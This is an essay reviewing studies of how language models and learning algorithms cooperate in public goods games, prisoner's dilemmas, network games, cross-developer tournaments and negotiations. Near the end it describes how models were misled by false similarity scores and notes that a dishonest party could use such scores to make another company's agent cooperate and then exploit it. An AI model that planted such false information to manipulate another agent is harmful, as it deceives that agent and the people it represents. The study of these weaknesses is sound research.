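The clearest cases of models cooperating less than people come from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. As in the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, each player chose every round whether to join the group that allowed rewards and punishments.

In the group with punishment, a member could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. If all seven players belonged to this group, someone who withheld all 20 tokens would gain about 15, because each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. But if the other six each spent one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18. A fairly mild punishment could therefore make free-riding unprofitable, as long as most of the others were willing to pay for it.

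The bottom five rows of the table show reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In this game, each player gets 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | – |
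| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Only Llama-3.3-70B matched people's contributions. The other three models without step-by-step reasoning contributed a good deal less than people, but always more than 5 tokens. All the reasoning models contributed even less, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero.

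Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning itself. A player that thinks through a single round will notice that free-riding earns more than contributing unless others punish it. o1-mini gave almost this explanation when it contributed nothing in the group without punishment. Models whose cooperation declined cited game-theoretic equilibrium far more often than models whose cooperation grew, which talked more about the benefit to the group. But a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, and the researchers relied on another model, GPT-4o, to categorize those reasons.

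The results for o3-mini do not fit this explanation very well. As its reasoning effort went from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0. Contributing more should have raised payoffs, so the loss must have come from punishment, which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. At high effort, the players ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished.

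The models also rank differently by payoff than by contribution. o1-preview made low contributions in about half of its choices, yet its players earned more on average than those running GPT-4o-mini, which never made low contributions. If cooperation means acting so that everyone ends up better off, a model's contributions only partly measure how cooperative it is.

The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from only one run each, so they are less certain than the others. GPT-5.2 also shows that a reasoning model need not start by defecting. In its matches with people, the other player usually had another round in which to respond to a defection, so step-by-step reasoning could just as well favour cooperation.

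People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did with only 0.06 punishments per reward. A group that relies so little on punishment might be more vulnerable to a determined free-rider than a group of people, but this can't be tested with seven copies of a model that never free-rides.

### Remembered defections

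A model's record of earlier rounds can also affect how much it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play copies of themselves in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from none to 80.

With no record of earlier rounds, most of the seven models defected more than half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. When they could see just the previous round, all of them cooperated at least 99% of the time. This fits the theory of repeated games, since players cannot punish a defection they do not know about.

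Cooperation fell as the record grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though the size of the drop varied a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a two-round record but 21% with an 80-round record, while Mistral-7B fell only from 97% to 85%. In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however long the record was.

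Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperation starts to break down when one player occasionally defects and the other defects in response. A player with a short record of past rounds soon can no longer see this exchange, but one with a long record continues to see both defections for many rounds. This prompts further retaliation, which adds more defections to the record.

To check whether the record's content mattered or only its length, the researchers kept it at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. They also paired copies of the same model, one that could see 80 rounds and one that could see only two. The copies with the longer record cooperated less than their partners, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

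Step-by-step reasoning reduced cooperation in some cases. Liu and colleagues found that, with an 80-round record, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of one game when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it had to write out its reasoning first. This is better evidence about reasoning than a comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4o, because those two models differ in many other ways. But the researchers picked the game that was hardest for each model, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

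The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show that models handle long records worse than people do. Liu and colleagues cite a human experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which long memories also reduced cooperation. People might still have an advantage because they forget, while a model gets an exact transcript. A developer could give a model some of that advantage by showing it only the last few rounds.

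Developers could also change how the model reasons. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a modest amount of training on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With an 80-round record, its cooperation with copies of itself rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a trust game that was not part of the training. They had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

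### Similar averages, different players

Models that cooperate about as often as people may still play quite differently. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models. Players in a network choose each round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect on all of them. Two neighbours who cooperate get 7 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 10. All other payoffs are zero, so a player gets nothing from a neighbour who defects, whether they cooperate or defect themselves. This makes the game milder than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

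The researchers tested nine models that anyone can download, using the same model for every player in each simulation. Cooperation rates differed widely between models. The researchers then examined a version of Llama 4 more closely because its average cooperation rate was nearest to the human one, so the similarity between those two averages is expected.

The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated. The standard deviations in brackets, in percentage points, measure how much individual players differed from one another.

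| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In the uneven network, some players had two neighbours and others as many as 16. Llama 4 cooperated less than people in three of the four cases. Cooperation among both people and AI players fell in the early rounds and then levelled off.

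The AI players differed from one another less than people did, and in three of the four cases much less. A group of people usually includes some who keep cooperating when others don't and some who hardly ever cooperate, but a group of copies of one model may include neither. Switching to a different model could therefore change how every member behaves at once.

Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours differently than people did. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. It also depended on whether the person had cooperated in that round. Llama 4's reactions were often steeper, and in the grid with fixed neighbours, they went in the opposite direction to people's after it had defected. Replacing a fifth of the AI players with players that chose at random brought some of the results closer to the human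 ones but did not remove this difference.

An average close to the human one is therefore weak evidence of what models would do under other conditions. If the payoffs changed or a few players started to defect, people and Llama 4 might react quite differently.

### Learning without human examples

The best-matched evidence that AI systems cooperate less than people comes from algorithms much simpler than language models. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learning algorithms with pairs of people in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. These algorithms start with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error.

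In the simplest version, the algorithm keeps a table with one row for each possible result of the previous round, such as both players having cooperated. Each row has an estimate of the long-term payoff from cooperating and another from defecting. The algorithm usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took partway towards the sum of the payoff it just received and a discounted estimate of what it can earn from then on.

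Suppose the algorithm's estimate for cooperating is 300 and it earns 40 by cooperating. Its best estimate for the situation that follows is 320, and it values future payoffs at 90% of present ones. The new value is 40 + 0.9 × 320 = 328. If the algorithm moves its estimate 15% of the way to this new value, the estimate rises from 300 to 304.2.

In the game Kasberger and colleagues used, players got 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Mutual cooperation gave each player 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. Combining these three payoffs with four weights on the future made 12 versions of the game. For human players, the weight was the chance of another round, which was between 50% and 95%.

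Some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma make cooperation much riskier than others. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 40 points per round, there is a 50% chance of another round, and the other player will either cooperate until someone defects or always defect. With the first kind of partner, steady cooperation earns 80 points on average, compared with 75 for defecting from the start. With the second, cooperating in the first round and defecting afterwards earns 37 on average, compared with 50 for always defecting. Since a player can gain only 5 points by trying to cooperate but can lose 13, it is the better choice only if the player is more than 72% sure of having a cooperative partner. If mutual cooperation earns 48 points and there is a 95% chance of another round, the player needs to be only 3% sure.

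With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When the reward for mutual cooperation was low and another round was unlikely, the algorithms never cooperated, while people sometimes did. With more random exploration, the algorithms cooperated more than people when the reward for cooperation and the weight on the future were both very high, but still less than people when these were low or moderate.

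The algorithms also learned a peculiar strategy of cooperating only after a round in which both players defected. When both players follow this rule, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. This pattern disappeared when the algorithms learned in larger groups with changing partners. Kasberger and colleagues leave open whether different designs would close the gap with people.

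With this method, an algorithm learns to cooperate only after cooperation has been rewarded. If one algorithm cooperates while the other defects, the cooperator gets 12 and learns to avoid cooperating. More exploration may have helped because it gave the two algorithms more chances to try cooperating at the same time.

The GPT-3.5 agents mentioned above, from an earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, played the same game and cooperated at high rates. The contrast suggests that language models' training makes them more likely to cooperate than agents that learn only from their own payoffs. The cause might be the human text they learn from, which includes a lot of advice about trust and fairness. It might also be the later stage of training, in which companies reward a model for being helpful to users.

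None of these studies compares the same model before and after it was trained to be helpful. The closest evidence is from Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, who tested some Llama models alongside versions that other people had modified to refuse fewer requests. The modified versions cooperated at different rates from the originals, so this kind of training probably affects cooperation, but the result doesn't show that training for helpfulness increases it. Training for helpfulness is not enough on its own to make a model cooperate as much as people do, because Phi and o1-mini are also meant to be helpful assistants and both cooperated less.

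If these explanations are right, AIs that learn mainly by competing for rewards could cooperate less well than people or today's chatbots. But the evidence for this comes from algorithms that store a small table of numbers, and a more capable learner might learn to cooperate more easily.

### Points, prompts and familiar games

Language models have probably been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they might repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to the situation. Gao and Raffo, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, tried to prevent this by leaving out the game's name and labelling the choices with colours. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because textbooks explain both why a rational player defects in a single round and why cooperation can be rational over many rounds.

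A model in these experiments gets nothing for its points, which may make it easier to be generous. But a model that negotiates for a company doesn't keep the company's profits either, so in this respect the experiments may be closer to real use than they seem. The instructions could differ, though, since a company might tell its agent to get the best price, whatever the other side loses.

The models' instructions differed between experiments, so we should be careful about comparing cooperation rates across these studies. Gao and Raffo told each model to maximise its own points and to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Liu and colleagues told theirs to aim for long-term rewards, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. Within a single study, a model's behaviour can be fairly stable. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and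 rewrote the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, played only against people. The results for models playing each other come from older or smaller models, and more capable ones may behave differently.

Nearly all of the models that played another AI also faced copies of themselves. Copies tend to open and respond in the same way, so they can easily settle into cooperation or defection. Games between copies therefore cannot show whether AIs with different training and goals cooperate less well than people do.

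## AI systems from different developers playing each other

Experiments on people nearly always pair two different people, so the closest AI equivalent pairs two different models. If a customer's buying agent fails to reach a deal with a shop's agent, the failure could have any of three causes. One developer may have trained its model to be less cooperative than the other, the customer and the shop want different prices, and each agent may trust the other less because it comes from another developer. To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed.

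### How far models differ in cooperation

Affonso compared how 25 models from seven developers tend to behave in 38 games, including auctions, guessing contests and social dilemmas. The models made 826,990 decisions over 51,906 matches. Their instructions gave them no personality and described the opponent only as another player, so neither the users' goals nor the opponent's name can explain the differences in the models' behavior.

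The models behaved similarly in competitive games, with competitiveness scores ranging only from 0.28 to 0.38. In coordination games, they made matching choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. In ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

| Developer | Models | Least cooperative | Most cooperative |
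|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Thinking), 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5% |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | GPT-4.1, 53.7% |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | V3, 31.0% | R1, 36.6% |
| Alibaba | 1 | Qwen 3.5 Flash, 49.4% | – |
| Mistral | 1 | Ministral 14B, 37.5% | – |
| Meta | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 19.9% | – |

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The support for this is thin, because the paper gives averages for each developer but no matching calculation for size or reasoning, and OpenAI's and Google's models each span most of the range of cooperation found across all the models. Affonso also compared how the models worded their explanations, and only Anthropic's models clearly resembled one another.

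Anthropic's larger models also had easier partners. The nine most advanced models in the study played only against simple fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates, while the other 16 also played each other and themselves. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, compared with 50% for the partners of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. With partners who cooperated half the time, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first. The figure for Haiku 4.5 is about 37%, so the gap between the two models' cooperation rates shrinks from roughly 32 points to 12. This correction is rough because a partner's moves depend partly on the model's own.

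Cooperation rates also changed a lot between model generations, in opposite directions at Google and OpenAI. The rate for Google's fast, cheap Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

Neither trend holds across all of the developer's models. The steep fall at OpenAI comes from comparing its smallest models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing an agent's model with a newer one from the same developer can therefore make the agent much more or much less cooperative.

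The results for Llama 3.3 70B are a reason to treat all these rates with caution. It contributed more than people did in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, but here it cooperated only a fifth of the time, and more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). The letter standing for "cooperate" could change from round to round, which may have confused a weaker model. If so, the rates partly reflect mistakes about the letters as well as the models' willingness to cooperate.

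### What happens when different types meet

Affonso also followed cooperation over ten rounds and found three types of player.

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and still in 57% of last rounds, when its partner could no longer punish a defection.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in no tenth round.
- GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start.

Affonso suggests that models of the first type may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not have applied backward induction. Like Google's models, GPT-4.1 tended to defect in the last round, where its cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%. Experienced human players behave similarly, tending to cooperate until near the end.

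Suppose each of these types follows a simple rule when they play each other for ten rounds. The first type plays tit for tat in all ten rounds. The second cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every later round, and it always defects in round ten. The third always defects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player in each row earns the following points.

| Player | Against one that cooperates to the end | Against one that defects in the last round | Against one that always defects |
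|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates to the end | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Defects in the last round | 32 | 28 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 14 | 10 |

If a player that cooperates to the end meets a last-round defector, both earn 3 points in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, for totals of 32 and 27. Together they earn 59 points, compared with 60 for two steady cooperators and 56 for two last-round defectors, so the difference in type mostly affects how the points are divided.

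An unconditional defector does far more damage. It gets 5 points in the first round and its partner gets 0. The partner then defects too, so each earns 1 point in every later round, and the defector finishes with 14 points and its partner with 9. Two steady cooperators and two unconditional defectors would earn a total of 80 points if the cooperators played each other and the defectors played each other, but only 46 if each cooperator played a defector. Testing each model only against copies of itself would miss this loss.

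Mistakes can also make a mixed pair do worse. Suppose the steady cooperator accidentally defects in round five against the unforgiving last-round defector. The defector then defects in every later round, and the cooperator, which copies its partner's previous move, defects from round seven. Each ends with 21 points. Without the mistake, the cooperator would have scored 27 and the defector 32. Real models are not quite this rigid, but Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of its partners' defections.

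*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse in actual matches. A small model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with each other, but every match between a larger model and the small one fell into mutual defection. Step-by-step reasoning weakened both patterns. The larger models had answered defection with defection, which did not require them to distrust unfamiliar models.

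In Affonso's tournament, too, cooperative models cooperated less against models that defected. Most of the 16 models cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often. Five matches for each pairing in every game should have produced 54,560 matches, but the whole study had only 51,906, so some apparently did not take place.

Averaged across the 16 models, the cooperation rate was about 30%. That is below the 37% Affonso cites for people in a single prisoner's dilemma, even though the models played repeated games, which usually make cooperation easier. This is as close as the study comes to showing that a mixed group of AIs cooperates less than people. But the 30% also includes matches against copies of the same model and fixed programs, most of the models were small or cheap, and the human figure is unreliable.

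### Different instructions to the same model

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same model then turned its strategies into short programs, which played each other for 1,000 rounds at a time. All the programs in a tournament came from one model, so the tournaments compared different user instructions rather than different developers.

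The table gives the average points per round. Two steady cooperators would earn 3 each and two steady defectors 1 each.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Two cooperative | One cooperative, one aggressive | Two aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.00 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.99 |

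In the mixed pairs, the aggressive and cooperative sides earned almost the same. With strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini, a user who asked for aggression would have earned about a third of what two cooperative agents earned, because the cooperative programs soon stopped cooperating. A single word in the instructions could therefore reduce earnings as much as a large difference in disposition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs lost less because the aggressive ones still cooperated fairly often.

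An aggressive attitude is only a rough proxy for a user's goals. Two agents told to be cooperative could still fail to agree if one had to buy below $50 and the other had to sell above $60. The experiment isolates the effect of telling agents to adopt a different attitude, but it doesn't test conflicts between users' goals.

Zúñiga Bolívar then tested which attitude would spread if successful agents multiplied. The simulation repeatedly copied one of 12 agents, favouring those with higher scores, and removed another, until all 12 had the same attitude. He ran it 500 times for each combination of the four models and three ways of writing the prompt. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and no moves went wrong, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and the neutral attitude in the other two.

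The results were worse when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten was randomly reversed, with aggressive agents taking over in 52% to 77% of runs. But they would have taken over in about 67% of runs even if scores had no effect, because they started as two-thirds of the agents. They exceeded that rate in only three of the 12 combinations.

Aggressive strategies can take over without ending cooperation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, two aggressive programs playing each other earned 2.43 points each per round, up from 1.00. Zúñiga Bolívar sees a danger in this because the rewritten aggressive strategies also spread more easily. But a pair can earn 2.43 points each only by cooperating much of the time, so the rewriting had also made the strategies less aggressive.

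Like Affonso, Zúñiga Bolívar finds that outcomes follow the developer more closely than anything else he measured, but he does not claim that the developer causes them, and his own comparisons give reason to doubt that it does. With the basic prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents won 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2% for each of the other three models. One of those three was Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from Google, so two models from one developer differed as much as models from different developers.

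The ranking of developers by how cooperative their models are also varies between studies. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of these four models, while the related GPT-5 Mini was among the least cooperative in Affonso's study. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. Vallinder and Hughes, who used older models and a donation game, ranked Anthropic first for cooperation, Google second and OpenAI last. An agent could therefore learn little about a partner from its developer's name unless it also knew the partner's model version and instructions.

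Zúñiga Bolívar's study shows how differently the models play when they get the same request. He did not mix programs written by different models, and he asks whether mixed populations would behave in ways that neither model's population does alone.

### Labels that split a group

Knowing that a partner is different can make agents cooperate less well even when they all want the same thing. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, grouped 9 to 25 agents from three to five families of freely downloadable models. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they voted to remove members one by one until only a few remained. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained from being elected or from staying in.

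In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The researchers divided the agents into clusters based on which ones followed each other's votes. They scored how closely the clusters matched the model families, where a score near 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the results for nine agents, three from each of three families.

| What the agents saw | Comparison | Leader election | Removal game |
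|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Clusters and true families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | Clusters and true families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Clusters and the names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | Clusters and true families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Agents from different model families did not form factions when they had no labels. They did when they saw each other's family names, and when the names were false, the factions mostly followed the false names. The factions therefore came from what the agents had been told about each other, not from real differences in how they wrote or reasoned. Names such as Qwen and Gemma carry reputations, so Del Giudice and colleagues also tried labelling agents with arbitrary colours such as teal and coral. The colours also produced factions, and with 12 agents in the removal game these were stronger than the factions produced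 by family names.

The factions made the groups less effective. On average, groups with labels took 30% more rounds and produced 55% more text, and they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without labels. Groups with labels were also about 10% less likely to answer difficult science questions correctly when the agents had to elect a leader whose answer would count for the group.

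Nine agents that must settle on one name, with only two messages each per round, need some way to narrow the choice. Voting for someone with the same label is an obvious way to do that, but it leads each family to a different candidate. So the agents could have split along family lines without disliking outsiders.

The experiment isolates the effect of awareness of difference well, because the same mix of models played with true labels, false labels or no labels. But no agent could gain at the others' expense, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether labels would make an agent cheat in a social dilemma. The models were also fairly small. A developer who controls the whole group can avoid the problem by hiding the labels, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, but an agent that negotiates with another company will usually know whom it is dealing with.

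### Being told that the other reasons alike

Information about the other player can also help in a social dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and its partner got 0. The researchers also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%.

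When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows what happened as the stated similarity rose.

| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then stopped cooperating by 100% |
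| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Many of the models that cooperated explained their choice with a calculation. Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *s* and will otherwise defect. If A cooperates, it gets 2 when B does the same and 0 otherwise, or 2*s* on average. If A defects, B defects either way and A gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better when *s* is above 50%.

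The calculation also predicts that players will start to cooperate at lower scores if they gain more from the other player's cooperation. Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, so that mutual cooperation paid 5 and the threshold fell to 20%. Three of the five models they retested did start to cooperate at much lower scores. These models were apparently trying to earn points for themselves, since their explanations seldom mentioned the total for both players.

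Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. The argument against doing so is that A's choice does not cause B's, and A gets one more point by defecting whatever B does. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned this way even at 100% similarity, and concluded that two identical agents would both defect. Two agents could reason alike in most other matters but take opposite sides on this question, and the one that cooperates would then get nothing.

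Similarity helped less in a public goods game with three players. If each of the other two has an independent 50% chance of following the first player's choice, both will follow it only 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether.

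The wording also affected cooperation, although telling a model that its partner is 30% different should have the same effect as telling it that the partner is 70% similar. When told how different their partner was, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Both cooperated more when the same information was given as a similarity.

Kundu and colleagues then had five of the models, from four developers, play each other with similarity scores based on their answers to real test questions. When the scores measured agreement on moral dilemmas, the players averaged 1.73 points, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated. When the scores measured agreement on a very hard exam, on which the models gave different answers, the players averaged 1.02 points. The models and the game were the same in both cases, so the difference came from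 the information about similarity.

These averages can hide exploitation. If GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated, the average would be 1.8, the same as the highest average in the experiment. But GPT-5.4 mini would get 3 points from every match with another model, and its partner would get none.

The models were also easy to mislead. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated if the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but not always when they were 100%. In another test, the models judged their own similarity to a partner from its answers and reasoning. They rated it high even for the hard exam, and the average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62. Greater trust made the players better off in this test, but a dishonest company could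 use a false score to make another company's agent cooperate and then exploit it.

AI systems from different developers can still cooperate if each expects the other to reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on this expectation and not on whether the players were the same model. This supports Ngo's argument that common ground matters, but it also suggests that today's models from different developers may have enough of it to cooperate.

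### Do people form factions too?

Humans show similar effects. Del Giudice and colleagues cite work going back to Tajfel (1970), which found that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and favouritism brings them no material gain. Kundu and colleagues cite Burger and colleagues (2004), who found that people were more helpful to strangers who shared something as trivial as a birthday with them.

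Factions among AI agents are therefore not enough evidence on their own that AIs cooperate less well than people. To test that, researchers would have to give nine people and nine agents the same voting game, with and without coloured labels, and compare how much the labels worsened each group's performance. Neither study did this. In addition, most of the human experiments measured how people shared rewards or helped one another, and people who favour their own side when sharing money might still agree quickly on a leader if the whole group would otherwise fail.

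## Negotiation between language models

A buyer and a seller disagree about the terms of their deal, unlike agents electing a leader, who all want the vote to succeed. The buyer and seller may also have to work out which deal would create the most value. Two agents that are willing to cooperate can still end up with a poor contract, so researchers need more than one measure of success.

### What counts as a successful negotiation

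Suppose a factory makes umbrellas for 10 each, and a shop can sell up to 100 of them for 25 each. Every umbrella sold creates a surplus of 15, so the best contract is for 100 umbrellas and creates 1,500. Two pairs of agents each negotiate ten such contracts. One pair always agrees, but only on 60 umbrellas. The other pair agrees on 100 umbrellas eight times and fails to agree twice.

| | Agreement rate | Surplus created | Share of the possible surplus |
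|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees on 60 umbrellas | 100% | 9,000 | 60% |
| Agrees on 100 umbrellas, but fails twice | 80% | 12,000 | 80% |

The pair with the perfect agreement rate wastes twice as much value. The share of the possible surplus that a pair captures is its agreement rate multiplied by the average share captured in each deal, so a pair can agree often and still lose much of the surplus through poor deals.

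Delay also lowers the value of a deal. If each extra round of talks takes away a tenth of the remaining value, a contract worth 1,500 in the first round is worth 1,215 in the third.

A deal can also leave one side worse off than no deal. If the shop agrees to pay 26 per umbrella for 100 umbrellas, it loses 100 and the factory gains 1,600. The total is still 1,500, which is 100% of the possible surplus, but the two have not cooperated, because the shop would have been better off walking away.

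*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) splits an agent's own gains into agreement rate and gain per deal in the same way. It also counts the deals that agents made when the seller's lowest price was above the buyer's highest, where the right result is no deal. The most advanced of the 13 agents nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained from it. The agents negotiated with a scripted program, so the results are only weak evidence of how two models would negotiate with each other.

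### Models compared with rational bargainers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, along with a message, and get nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds. Both are also told in their instructions what share of its payoff each loses with every extra round, which ranges from 10% to 60%.

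Liang and Xu calculated how two perfectly rational players would bargain if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. The table compares this benchmark with 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself.

| | Agreement rate | Rounds needed | Share of the possible surplus | Share left after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational players | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
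| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Most capable three | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle three | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Least capable three | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

More capable models agreed on better contracts but took longer to do so, and the value lost to delay cancelled their advantage. Speed depended a good deal on the particular model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three least capable models, needed 2.45 rounds and kept 79% of the possible surplus after delay, while Qwen3-Max, one of the most capable, needed 3.75 rounds and kept 51%.

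I would not give the delay much weight, though. Two language models can exchange offers in seconds, and the penalty for each round was just a number in the prompt. Liang and Xu treat the delay as a stress test. Without it, the most capable models lost only about 1% of the possible surplus, which is close to perfect cooperation in this simple setting.

Capability made a clearer difference to mistakes. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse such offers. The figure was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. The least capable group's agreement rate of 96.8% therefore includes many deals that one agent should have rejected.

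Hidden information explains very little of the models' losses here. Both sides know that a sale is worth making, so between rational players the buyer's secret would have caused only a small delay. The theorem showing that some loss is unavoidable applies when the two sides are unsure whether a sale is worth making.

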